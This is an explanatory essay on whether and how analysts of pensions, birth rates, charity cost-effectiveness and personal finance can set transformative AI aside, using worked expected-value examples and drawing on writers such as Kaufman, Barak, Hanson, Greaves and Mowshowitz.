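# Setting transformative AI aside when analysing ordinary social problems

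## What it means to set transformative AI aside

Setting transformative AI aside means considering only futures in which artificial intelligence, however useful, does not radically change society. This is common in long-range social analysis, where economists, demographers and campaigners study problems decades ahead. Some analysts do it because they expect no such change, while others think the change likely but set it aside anyway. Pensions are the clearest example, because governments promise today what they will pay out in thirty or forty years. The OECD (2025) notes that governments and pension planners need long-run economic projections to make such decisions well.

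A hypothetical country is projecting its public pension system to 2060. Today's workers fund today's pensions, so the required contribution rate is the average pension, as a share of the average wage, multiplied by the number of pensioners per worker. There are now three workers per pensioner and the average pension is 45 per cent of the average wage, so workers must contribute 15 per cent of their wages. By 2060, ageing will leave only two workers per pensioner. If pensions rose in line with wages, the rate would have to rise to 22.5 per cent. But this country raises pensions only in line with prices, and its forecasters assume that productivity will keep growing at its past rate of 1.2 per cent a year and that wages will grow with it. Over 34 years, wages grow by half and the average pension falls to 30 per cent of the average wage. The required rate is then 15 per cent again, so the minister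 can announce that the system is sound.

The 1.2 per cent figure already includes the no-transformation assumption, which is the decision to reason only about a future without transformative AI. If AI lifted wage growth to 10 per cent a year from 2040, the required rate in 2060 would be below 3 per cent. If AI did most of the work in place of people, output might rise sharply while the wages that fund the system shrank, and a very rich country could run out of money for pensions. Using 1.2 per cent rules out both outcomes, even if the forecasters never mentioned AI. Liu and McKibbin (2025), for instance, base their projections of world output on productivity growth, population ageing and climate change. In a projection like this, AI would most naturally enter through the productivity figure.

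### How large a change counts

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A future is ordinary if AI is useful and disruptive but does not cause that much change within the period studied, and transformed if it does, whether the result is good or bad. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Sumner lists three scenarios that are easy to classify. A dramatic slowdown in AI progress would leave the future ordinary. Billions of robots with human-level intelligence, or a superintelligence that moved the world in a direction Sumner cannot imagine, would transform it.

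Other writers define transformative AI differently, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compare four definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe require long-term impacts that may be as profound as the industrial revolution, while Dafoe's earlier definition required only radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Michael Horowitz has the least demanding definition, AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Today's chatbots arguably meet it, which would leave no ordinary future to study. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank electricity below the industrial revolution because it changed daily life but did not by itself change the nature of civilisation. An AI that mattered as much as electricity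 would therefore still belong to an ordinary future.

Economists often prefer a numerical threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, at which the world economy doubles in under three years. John Halstead's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a background study for the book *What We Owe the Future*, uses 10 per cent. Growth below either figure can still change a great deal. The historian Ian Morris, cited in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, points out that another century of growth at the past average of 3.5 per cent a year would make the world economy about thirty times larger. In the pension projection, wage growth of 5 per cent a year from 2040 would cut the required contribution to about 7 per cent, less than half of what the forecasters announced.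 An analyst who excludes only explosive growth therefore still has to justify assuming a 1.2 per cent trend.

The definition concerns changes to society, which are separate from the abilities of the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages: technical capability, deployment in the economy, and the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The pension horizon of 2060 lies between the two, so someone could accept both dates and still expect fairly ordinary pension finances in 2060. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence, so the gap between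 capability and social change matters more to anyone planning for 2060.

### Omission, stipulation, conditioning and prediction

A table of contribution rates to 2060 looks the same whatever its authors believe about AI. Any of four practices could have produced it, and each supports a different conclusion.

The forecasters may have left AI out, extending a trend without mentioning what might break it. A reader can then conclude only that a rate of 15 per cent is enough with these wages and this many workers. The reader cannot tell whether the forecasters considered AI and dismissed it or never considered it.

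Forecasters who stipulate that AI changes nothing fundamental ask the reader to suppose this for the sake of argument, much as a physics teacher ignores friction. They can then ask whether raising the retirement age would relieve the pension system more than raising contributions would. Their answer compares two policies in an imagined world, so it may be correct even if the supposition is almost certainly false. For the same reason, it doesn't give the probability that the real system will balance.

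Conditioning means working out what is likely given that some statement is true, here the statement that AI does not transform society by 2060. It commits the forecasters to more than a stipulation does, because they must describe the ordinary future as it would probably be, with all its uncertainty. Suppose they find that, in an ordinary future, there is a 70 per cent chance that a 15 per cent contribution will prove too low. That figure can go into a larger sum:

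chance of a shortfall = (chance in an ordinary future × probability of an ordinary future) + (chance in a transformed future × probability of a transformed future)

If the two futures are equally probable, the ordinary one contributes 35 percentage points to the overall chance of a shortfall, and the transformed one contributes between 0 and 50, depending on how AI affects wages. The overall chance is therefore between 35 and 85 per cent, and pension expertise alone cannot narrow that range.

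Forecasters can remove that range by predicting that a transformed future will not happen, or is too improbable to matter. The minister can then treat the 70 per cent as an unconditional forecast. But the prediction is a claim about technology, so the forecasters need evidence about technology to support it, of the sort Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer when they describe AI as a normal technology. Confusion arises when a critic attacks a stipulation as if it were a prediction, or when a minister repeats a conditional forecast without the condition.

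### Why conditioning is not "everything else stays the same"

An analyst who conditions on AI not having transformed society by 2060 cannot simply remove AI and hold everything else equal. There will be a reason the transformation did not happen, and that reason will often have its own effects on pensions. Researchers may have reached a technical limit, governments may have restricted the technology, investors may have lost their money and withdrawn, or a war may have destroyed the supply of chips.

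Conditioning on an ordinary future, one that AI does not transform, can make events that would prevent the transformation much more likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a great war that halts AI development before 2060, and an 80 per cent chance that AI transforms society by then if there is no such war. The probability of an ordinary future with the war is 5 per cent, and the probability of one without it is 19 per cent (a fifth of the remaining 95). Given an ordinary future, the probability of the war is therefore 5 out of 24, or about 21 per cent. For a colleague who thinks the chance of transformation without a war is only 10 per cent, it is below 6 per cent. So the more confidently an analyst expects transformation, the more likely a disruption such as war becomes once they condition on an ordinary future, and the less likely a smooth productivity trend is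 to describe that future.

Climate researchers have met the same problem with other technologies. Halstead criticises a well-known high-emissions scenario in which average world income reaches $140,000 per person by 2100 while people burn enormous amounts of coal. He argues that a world that rich would also have made progress on clean energy and would be willing to pay more to protect the environment. He makes the same argument about underground coal gasification, an unproven method of reaching deep deposits, because a future with advanced coal extraction would probably also have advanced low-carbon technology. An analyst who removes AI from a scenario for 2060 but keeps medical advances that depended on it is also being inconsistent.

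### What analysts say they are doing

Halstead's treatment of AI comes closest to conditioning. He wants to bet on what will happen rather than warn about what would happen if policy never changed, and he puts the probability of the highest emissions scenario closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100. But he adds that progress in AI could cause an explosion in economic growth and emissions, and he analyses that case separately. He gives AI-driven explosive growth this century a "decent chance" but thinks it unlikely to cause a climate catastrophe, mainly because rapid technical progress would probably make climate change much cheaper to solve. So although he presents the 1 in 1,000 figure as a bet on what will happen, it works as a forecast for an ordinary future, and the separate analysis covers the rest. He is not predicting that AI will stay ordinary, and he thinks it highly likely that his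 daughter will live through at least one of nuclear war, engineered pandemics or transformative AI.

In *After the Spike*, the economists Spears and Geruso (2025) calculate that if the whole world came to have 1.6 children for every two adults, the current American average, a peak population of 10 billion could fall below 2 billion within three hundred years. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), Spears expressed confidence in the "if-then nature of a population projection" but none in any exact future birth rate, though he still called depopulation the most likely future. Spears and Geruso grant that humanity may be on the cusp of a revolution in AI, but predict that "a weird future is unlikely to come to the rescue", at least in any simple or automatic way. This prediction is about how a transformation would affect birth rates,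 and leaves open whether AI will transform society. Part of their evidence for persistent decline is that, of 26 countries where lifetime births fell below 1.9 per woman, none has returned to a level that would stabilise its population. That record comes from a world without transformative AI, so it is much better evidence about an ordinary future than about a transformed one.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, states the condition outright. Hanson, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, argues that innovation keeps pace with the size of the world economy, that population will plausibly peak in about thirty years, and that innovation will then grind to a halt for centuries unless cheap human-level AI arrives in time to replace the missing people. To estimate how much innovation remains, he imagines an economy that doubles every D years until the peak and afterwards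 halves every H years for ever. Total output during the endless decline is finite and proportional to H. An economy that kept growing would produce an amount proportional to D × (2^(T/D) − 1) in T years. Setting the two equal gives

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

With D at 23.9 years and H at 60, T is about 43. Adding the thirty years before the peak, the world can expect roughly 73 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. H is 60 because population halves every two generations at a fertility rate of 1.48 children per woman. The assumption of no transformative AI matters at this step because Hanson uses population as a proxy for the economy, which fails once machines can do people's jobs.

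Hanson follows this conditional forecast with a prediction that reaching human-level AI by the deadline will be "quite a challenge". A reader can accept the forecast without accepting the prediction. In *Robin Hanson on Declining Fertility Rates*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he looks a couple of centuries ahead and describes costlier software, emptying cities and strained pay-as-you-go pensions, but doesn't mention AI as something that could change the course. Someone who heard only the interview would think the forecast was unconditional, although the essay makes it depend on AI.

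### Social problems and the everyday effects of AI

Birth rates, pensions and animal welfare would be problems even if nobody had invented AI, so an analyst can leave AI out and still have a complete subject. Much writing about AI itself also sets transformative AI aside, such as work on which jobs AI displaces, how schools should treat it, and what it does to news and art. This work discusses AI's effects but assumes a limit on how large they will be.

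That ceiling can be hard to place. Hanson, in *AI is Acceleration*, argues that most of the issues people have with AI are issues with the future in general, which AI merely brings forward. His examples include the electricity and water that data centres consume, students who use AI for assignments, and whether AI "slop" counts as art. All of these fit in an ordinary future. He also advises workers to insure against suddenly losing their jobs, because AI may replace nearly all human labour and push wages below what a human needs to live. That would be a transformed future by any of the stricter definitions. A study of jobs that assumes an ordinary future has to draw a line somewhere between translators losing their jobs and the end of wage labour. The advances that would displace the most workers are also the most likely to carry society past the ceiling, so the study leaves out the largest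 effects, and its estimate of job losses will tend to be lower than one that covers every future.

Analysts disagree about whether it is sensible to set transformative AI aside. Some defend the assumption because choices about pensions or schools make the most difference if AI stays ordinary, so that future deserves attention even from people who doubt it will come. Others argue that it is irresponsible for a government to count on AI to rescue its pensioners, because the pensioners would bear the risk. Critics answer that if a transformation is likely, looking decades ahead without it is wasted effort. Another group would have analysts compare several futures with different assumptions about AI.

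## The argument that choices matter most if AI stays ordinary

In *Personal AI Planning* (November 2024), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, writes that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He takes this seriously at work, because better models make it easier for an attacker to design a pathogen, which makes a detection system urgent. Outside work he has mostly ignored it. He saves for retirement and books dance gigs a year or more ahead. He looked at historical returns and utility prices when he decided to buy more solar panels and not to get a heat pump. He is raising his children for something like the world of the recent past.

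Kaufman admits that this looks odd, since he isn't planning for the future he expects. He argues that extremely capable AI would probably make things either very good or very bad, and that his private choices would change little in either case. If everyone ends up "rich, or dead", it hardly matters how much he saved. His choices have the most leverage, meaning they change the outcome most, if AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, so he plans for that.

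Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, gave similar advice in *You will be OK*, which he posted on 1 January 2026 out of concern for anxious young people on the forum LessWrong. Barak thinks a person who cannot influence some probability X of doom should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. He points out that Americans and Russians grew up under the threat of nuclear war and still went about their lives. Where people have some control, as with traffic accidents, he thinks they should wear a seat belt and then stop thinking about it. He limits the advice to individuals, and thinks governments and companies, including OpenAI, should prepare for catastrophes even if the probability is small.

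Barak sets aside only the catastrophes, while Kaufman also sets aside good transformations. Barak thinks the most likely outcome is an improvement in living standards as large as the one since pre-industrial times, so a twenty-year-old who follows his advice must still choose a career for a world that AI has changed enormously. One who follows Kaufman's can plan for a change on about the scale of the internet. The pension forecasters who assume wage growth of 1.2 per cent a year until 2060 need to make Kaufman's assumption, because a good transformation would throw off their projection as much as a bad one.

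Several readers objected to Barak's title. One wrote that "you will be OK" is a claim of fact, while most of the post supports a plan not to spend too much time worrying. Barak then wrote an addendum that separates a prediction (most people will probably do very well) from a working hypothesis (people should live from day to day as if they will). Only the working hypothesis depends on leverage. Kaufman illustrates the difference, because he lives as if AI will stay ordinary but doesn't believe it will.

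### The expected gain from acting

Let p be the probability of an ordinary future. Let D_N be how much better things go in an ordinary future if someone acts than if they do not, and let D_T be the same difference in a transformed future. Either number can be negative. Provided that acting does not change p,

expected gain = p × D_N + (1 − p) × D_T

Kaufman claims that D_T is close to zero for most of his private choices, so the expected gain is roughly p × D_N. If saving for retirement improves a person's life by 80 units in an ordinary future and by nothing in a transformed one, its expected gain is 72 for someone who thinks an ordinary future 90 per cent likely and 8 for someone who thinks it 10 per cent likely. Both should save, because the gain is positive whenever p is above zero. Two people can therefore agree on what to do even if they disagree about AI.

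The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of decision around a similar idea in 1954. In his example, which Judea Pearl retells in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), a businessman is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy without waiting for the result. Under this sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers one act to another whether or not some event occurs should also prefer it when they don't know if the event will occur. The saver's position is slightly weaker than the businessman's because saving is better in one future and merely no worse in the other, so the case for saving requires p to be above zero.

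Barak's addendum says that one reason to live as if things will be fine is that they probably will be. A commenter replied that people do not treat other risks this way. People avoid smoking even though most smokers, the commenter guessed, do not die of lung cancer, and parents protect their children from much less likely dangers. The commenter's point is consistent with the formula, since a small probability multiplied by a large difference can still be large. For the same reason, Kaufman can pay attention to an ordinary future even if he thinks it improbable. But he can ignore the transformed future only if D_T is small.

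### Whether private choices matter in a transformed future

The comparison with nuclear war supports Barak's argument less than it seems to. One commenter argued that preparing for a nuclear war mattered a great deal, because even simple precautions would have made survival much more likely. The commenter estimated that the United States already holds six months to a year of food and could extend that to two or three years fairly cheaply. Others doubted this, citing nuclear winter and the loss of phosphate fertiliser. If the commenter is right, people who ignored nuclear war because "either it doesn't happen or we all die" misjudged D_T, whatever they thought about the probability. However, the commenter thinks AI risk is much closer to all-or-nothing.

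"Rich, or dead" also omits futures in which some people become rich and others lose their livelihoods, which several of Barak's readers feared. One young commenter pointed out that Barak had a Harvard post, a well-paid job at OpenAI and probably more savings than the commenter could accumulate in a decade. The commenter compared his reassurance to that of someone on a hill as a tsunami approaches a village on the shore. Barak answered that in a true existential catastrophe his hill would be a two-inch mound of sand. He also expects AI to turn out well or badly for nearly everyone together. The more closely people's fortunes move together, the less one person's savings can matter, but in a very unequal transformed future they could matter more than they do now.

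A reader of *Personal AI Planning* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested an even larger effect. If AI produces treatments that greatly extend life, someone who is still healthy and can afford them when they become available might live for an extraordinarily long time. The reader doesn't act on this argument, partly because they expect progress to stall first, but suspects that even a small chance could justify more attention to money and health.

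For a saver, Kaufman's conclusion still holds, though these objections remove his reason for it. If savings might be decisive after a transformation, D_T is positive and saving looks better than he thought. But D_T is negative for a student who spends ten years training for a profession that AI then takes over, so the student can't dismiss the transformed future so easily.

### Costs that a transformation would waste

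Saving for retirement also has a cost, because the saver could have spent the money. Take a policy that costs 20 now and returns 100 later, but only in an ordinary future. There it gains 80, so D_N is 80. In a transformed future the 20 is simply lost, so D_T is −20, and

expected gain = 80p − 20(1 − p) = 100p − 20

The policy is worth its cost only if the probability of an ordinary future, p, is above 20 per cent. For any policy that returns nothing after a transformation, this break-even probability is the cost divided by the return. An analyst who thinks an ordinary future 50 per cent likely should expect a gain of 30, and a colleague who thinks it 10 per cent likely should expect a loss of 10. To settle whether the policy is worthwhile, they have to discuss how likely transformative AI is. If both look only at the ordinary future, both will calculate a gain of 80 and miss the disagreement.

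A saver who can get some of the money back has a lower break-even probability. A commenter in *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a discussion on the same forum, points out that American retirement accounts tie money up less than people suppose, since savers can often withdraw their own contributions early by moving them to another account. If the saver could recover 15 of the 20 when a transformation was clearly approaching, D_T would be −5 and the break-even probability would fall to about 6 per cent. This works only if the saver has enough warning and the money can still buy something worth having.

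Kaufman's own exceptions are mostly choices with drawbacks of this kind. He thinks installing the solar panels may have been a mistake, because the money would have been more useful if he could still move it, and he might rent a home if he did not already own one. He slightly favours putting up with trouble in his wrists and other joints over treatment that hurts now and helps later, because medicine may improve faster than it used to. He suggests that people deciding whether to have a child might have one sooner or wait, depending on how much they care about grandchildren or about the genetic advantages that children conceived a few years later might have.

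His other two exceptions are choices whose return AI directly changes. If his children were older, he would want to know how AI might affect the fields that interested them, and how quickly. He also suspects that financial markets are underreacting to AI, but he has not acted on this because it is hard to pick the companies that will gain. A bet on AI companies pays most if AI is transformative, and the no-transformation assumption excludes that case.

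Even when saving something is clearly right, the amount depends on p. Imagine someone dividing a fixed sum between spending now and spending in old age, with no interest, and assume that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing. Savings have value only in an ordinary future. The best division is the one at which an extra pound spent now adds as much wellbeing as an extra pound saved, after multiplying the latter by p. An extra pound adds wellbeing in inverse proportion to what the person is already spending, so the condition is

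1 / spending now = p / savings

and savings should equal p times present spending. Someone certain of an ordinary future saves half the sum. At a probability of 50 per cent they save a third, and at 10 per cent they save an eleventh. This is close to the rule of thumb in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a forum post that recommends saving some fixed percentage of what one would save in a normal world. The post places this between the advice of those who would save nothing because of AI and those who would save more than usual.

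### Projects that pay out at different times

The value of p depends on when a project's benefits arrive, since an ordinary future is less likely to last thirty years than two. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a transformation arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. At a constant hazard rate of 4 per cent, the probability that the world is still ordinary is 0.96², or 92 per cent, after two years and 0.96³⁰, or 29 per cent, after thirty.

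Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. One would pay 100 in year 30 and the other 40 in year 2, but neither would pay anything after a transformation. An analyst who assumes an ordinary future picks the project that pays 100. But the hazard rate reduces the value of that project to just under 30, and the value of the quicker one to about 37. The leverage argument correctly implies that either project is better than nothing, but it leads to the wrong choice between them. If both paid out in the same year, both payments would be multiplied by the same p, and the larger would still be worth more.

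The slow project is better if the hazard rate is below about 3.2 per cent a year. Uncertainty about the rate also favours the slow project. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 7 per cent, the average is still 4 per cent, but the chance of thirty ordinary years rises from 29 to about 43 per cent, because the lower rate leaves a good chance of a very long ordinary period. The slow project is then worth about 43 and beats the quick one, so the analyst who ignored AI would have made the right choice, but only by luck.

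GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, faced this problem in practice. In 2022 it reduced the value of future benefits by 4 per cent for each year of delay, of which 1.4 points covered catastrophes, political instability and major economic change. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a forum post from October that year, argued that 1.4 was too low for anyone who took AI researchers' forecasts seriously. At the time, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave even odds of transformative AI by 2040, eighteen years away. The post converted this into a constant yearly probability x by solving (1 − x)¹⁸ = 0.5, which gives 3.8 per cent. The same method gives 1.9 per cent for a survey of 738 experts with a median date of 2059.

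If GiveWell had raised its overall discount rate from 4 to 7 per cent, its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of deworming charities would have fallen by 45 or 46 per cent. A rate of 5 per cent would have cut it by 19 per cent. Deworming is vulnerable because much of its estimated benefit comes from higher incomes over several decades. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health who are focused on economic outcomes?*, another forum post, reaches the same conclusion about such programmes. Bednets, by contrast, protect children from malaria soon after a charity hands them out. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, a staff member at the Against Malaria Foundation reports that forecasts of advanced AI make no difference to their daily work of making distribution more efficient.

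Commenters on the GiveWell post doubted that a transformation would end the benefits of every project. AI might take years to affect the poorest countries much, so a deworming programme could go on raising incomes after the technology arrived. A child saved by a bednet might also live far longer, or far better, in a transformed future, which would make the bednet worth more than GiveWell's figure. The post's author accepted both points and agreed that the first weakened the conclusion. Applying one hazard rate to every kind of benefit assumes that D_T is zero for all of them. That is plausible for a small rise in income, which AI-driven growth would swamp, but much less plausible for a saved life.

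### Choices that change the probability of a transformation

The formula also assumes that p is the same whether or not someone acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed Savage's example to show what happens when acting changes p. In his version, the election is for mayor, and the businessman has good reason to think that buying the property would help the Democrat win. Pearl adds that the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city. He would be glad to own the property whoever had won, but he should not buy it before the vote.

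Pearl explains that Savage's principle works because the expected value of each act is a weighted average of its values in the possible cases, and the weights are the same for both acts. If an act makes one case more likely, the weights differ and the principle can fail. The principle still holds if the act is only correlated with a case. For example, people who save for retirement may be more likely to believe in an ordinary future, and may even be right more often, but their saving does not make the future ordinary. *The Sure Thing* (2021) also treats the principle as fallible rather than as a law of logic.

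If acting changes the probability of an ordinary future from p to q, the formula needs a third term:

expected gain = q × D_N + (1 − q) × D_T + (q − p) × (V_N − V_T)

Here V_N and V_T are the values of the ordinary and transformed futures if nobody acts. Suppose a government invests its pension reserve in data centres. The investment gains 10 in an ordinary future and nothing in a transformed one, but it also speeds up AI and so lowers the probability of an ordinary future from 50 to 48 per cent. Without the third term, the expected gain is 4.8. Suppose also that the ordinary future is worth 1,000. If the transformed future is worth nothing, the third term is −20 and the investment has an expected loss of 15.2. If the transformed future is worth 2,000, the third term is +20 and the expected gain is 24.8. The government therefore cannot judge the investment without deciding whether a transformed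 future would be better than an ordinary one.

Evaluating ordinary and transformed futures separately can even suggest progress when nothing has improved. Pearl describes a statistical effect, named after the comedian Will Rogers, in which moving a member of one group to another raises the average of both. For example, three futures might be equally likely: an ordinary one worth 40, a slow transformation worth 60 and a fast one worth 100. If a law delays the slow transformation until just after the study period, without making anyone's life better or worse, that future now counts as ordinary. The average value of an ordinary future then rises from 40 to 50 and that of a transformed future from 80 to 100, although the overall average has not changed.

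One of Barak's critics illustrated the point about influence with a ship's captain who, told by the crew that there is an 80 per cent chance of hitting an iceberg, tells them to concentrate on the 20 per cent in which the ship is safe. This is absurd because the captain can steer. Barak's advice was for people who cannot influence the outcome, but another commenter replied that everyone in a democracy has some influence, so the advice encourages passivity. Barak denied this and urged readers to hold governments and companies to account. Kaufman similarly exempts his work from the argument. A single voter changes p by a tiny amount, but someone who cares about everybody's welfare must multiply that amount by the whole difference between the two futures. So although the third term is safe to drop when deciding about solar panels, it may be the largest of the three when voting on AI policy.

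### When nobody knows what the choice would do

So far D_T has been a number, but often nobody can estimate it. For example, a policy that raises the birth rate would add people to a transformed future, where they might share in great abundance or might find that nobody needs their work. An analyst might assume that such unknown effects cancel out, and so count only the ordinary future. Philosophers have argued about a more general form of this step since James Lenman published *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* in 2000. Lenman objected to the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. He argued that we have almost no idea what the long-term consequences of our actions will be, so on that view we have almost no idea what we ought to do.

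Trivial acts have large unforeseen effects. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), describes stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both people's journeys home, and they delay others by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay changes which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a consequence of stopping to help.

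These effects almost certainly don't balance out. Suppose each one is worth either +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The total's average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, reaching about 80 after 10,000 of them. The unforeseen effects of helping the old lady will almost certainly outweigh the help itself, whether they are good or bad overall.

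The effects can cancel in expected value. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves thinks we should give the two stories equal probability, so that together they add nothing to the expected gain. She calls problems of this sort simple cluelessness. Most private choices probably raise no harder problem. One of Kaufman's dance gigs might affect a world with superintelligent machines in many ways, but we have no reason to think that accepting the gig is more likely to do good than harm there.

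Giving the stories equal probability relies on some version of the principle of indifference, under which possibilities are equally likely if we have no more evidence for one than for another. Lenman and many other philosophers reject the principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability of red seems to be one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when they are red and nine other named colours. Greaves replies that this rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors and statisticians depend on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials, and the two stories about the dictator match so exactly that she sees no doubt about how to divide the probability between them.

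Complex cluelessness arises when we have real reasons to expect one act to have better long-term effects than another, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. In Greaves's example, a bednet saves a child's life. The child adds to the population, both directly and through any children they later have, although lower child mortality also affects how many children other families choose to have. Some serious arguments imply that a larger population would be harmful, and others imply that it would be beneficial. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments are not mirror images, and no sensible version of the principle of indifference requires us to give each side a probability of one half just because the debate is unresolved.

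The birth-rate policy is a complex case. The people it adds might enjoy an abundance that no one would otherwise have enjoyed, or they might strain a support system that a government had to build for people without wages. These effects depend on different claims about economics and politics, so they would balance exactly only by coincidence. Writing D_T = 0 for this policy is therefore a substantive judgement, although in a table it looks the same as leaving out an effect that nobody could foresee.

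In such cases, an orthodox Bayesian, who represents every uncertainty with a single probability, would put a best estimate of D_T into the formula. Greaves also considers using a set of probability assignments that the evidence leaves open. An act may then have a higher expected value than an alternative on some assignments and a lower one on others. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every assignment in the set. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any assignment, so it can leave a person with no permissible act.

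Other philosophers dispute Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), Yim argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. A forum discussion of *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* defends the opposite view, that high stakes we cannot see do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. Alan Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), considers whether consequentialism could survive by counting only short-term consequences that are not too specific. That restriction would work better for evaluating bednets than pensions, which are meant to pay out decades later.

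How much the dispute matters to an analyst depends on p, the probability of an ordinary future. In the earlier example, a policy gains 80 in an ordinary future. If reasonable estimates of D_T run from −50 to +50 and p is 80 per cent, the expected gain lies between 54 and 74, so the policy is worthwhile anywhere in that range. If p is only 20 per cent, the expected gain lies between −24 and 56. The analyst can be sure that the expected gain is positive only if p is above about 38 per cent. Someone who expects AI to stay ordinary can therefore leave these unknown effects out at little risk, but someone who expects a transformation, as Kaufman does, has to show that they are small or that they cancel.

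## The argument that counting on a transformation is irresponsible

These calculations all allow a government to neglect its pension system once it is confident enough that AI will transform society. Some writers resist that conclusion even when the transformation seems likely. They think a government or a parent should plan for an ordinary future without first estimating how likely it is, because other people will suffer if the transformation never comes.

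Sumner makes this argument about public finance. He writes that current fiscal policy is increasingly unsustainable by the usual measures, although very fast growth from AI could change that. He thinks governments should not set fiscal policy by assuming that "we'll win the lottery". But he grants that many AI experts put the odds of such growth close to 100 per cent. He also grants that some of the others expect human extinction rather than business as usual, so neither group has much reason to worry about public debt.

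Spending the rent on lottery tickets is foolish mainly because tickets almost never win. Even if a ticket had a 95 per cent chance of winning, buying it would carry a 5 per cent chance of eviction, and that risk would be hardest to excuse if the money were another family's rent. Sumner's rule needs a reason like this, which holds even when the odds are good. He doesn't give one, and offers the rule simply as his view of good policy.

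Olivia Mitchell, a pension economist at the Wharton School, has given savers similar advice in response to Elon Musk's belief that AI will make saving for retirement obsolete. She calls this belief risky and potentially damaging because optimistic scenarios may fail, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026). Her warning concerns savers' own interests and is not yet a claim about duty.

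### Advice for people who expect disaster

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, addresses readers who fear that AI will kill everyone. He shares their fear, and thinks artificial general intelligence will very likely destroy everything of value if it arrives reasonably soon. He still tells them that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even if they think doom is close and very probable.

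One of Mowshowitz's reasons is that an ordinary future could still happen. Most of the others concern the present. People who are unready for an ordinary future know it, and this causes them stress now. Their families worry, and colleagues judge them by how they live. They find it harder to relate to everyone else, and harder to admit a mistake once doing so would be ruinous. They also gain little from living as though there were no tomorrow, which he thinks is fun for a day, a week or perhaps a month. Even the most extreme forecasts he has seen leave enough years for them to face the consequences.

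Mowshowitz's clearest example is debt. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2033 must either prepare to repay it, and so gains little, or face serious trouble if the world is still there in 2033. He applies this even to someone who fully shares Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that advanced AI is almost certainly fatal, and inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapses. That person would still have a good chance of being alive when the loan fell due. Mowshowitz also recommends having children, because he would rather exist for a while than never exist.

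Immediate benefits lower the break-even probability. The earlier policy, which cost 20 and returned 100 only in an ordinary future, broke even if that future had a probability of 20 per cent. If being prepared also brings 15 in peace of mind and family trust, whatever happens later, the net cost falls to 5 and the break-even probability to 5 per cent. If the immediate benefits are worth more than 20, the policy is worthwhile at any probability. Mowshowitz can therefore give the same advice to people with very different forecasts, although he is still weighing costs and benefits.

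He makes exceptions for taking a fixed-rate mortgage and for doing the things one most wants to do a little earlier. He thinks people whose decisions bear directly on a catastrophe should calculate, and he accepts that borrowing would be justified for someone with enough confidence in an early upheaval and a good use for the money. He also rejects critics' inference that if worried people go on saving and raising families, nobody really believes in the danger and everyone can ignore it. A person can have good reason to keep saving while thinking catastrophe likely.

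### Whether the rule is a duty

A finance ministry has obligations that a private saver lacks, and these are a stronger reason to fund pensions than peace of mind. Its pensioners paid contributions for decades in return for a promised pension. If the ministry stops funding those pensions because AI will probably make the country rich, and AI does not, an eighty-year-old can't go back to work to make up the loss. Even at good odds, it is much harder to justify gambling with a pensioner's income than with one's own money, because the pensioner never agreed to the bet and could not recover from losing it.

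This is the best reason for Sumner's rule, because it holds whether the chance of failure is 5 per cent or 50. But today's workers have not agreed to anything either. If the ministry raises their contributions and AI then makes everyone wealthy, it will have taken money from people when they were relatively poor to spend on them, or on others, once they are rich. The obligation to pensioners is a reason to keep the system solvent, but it doesn't settle how much workers should pay to do so.

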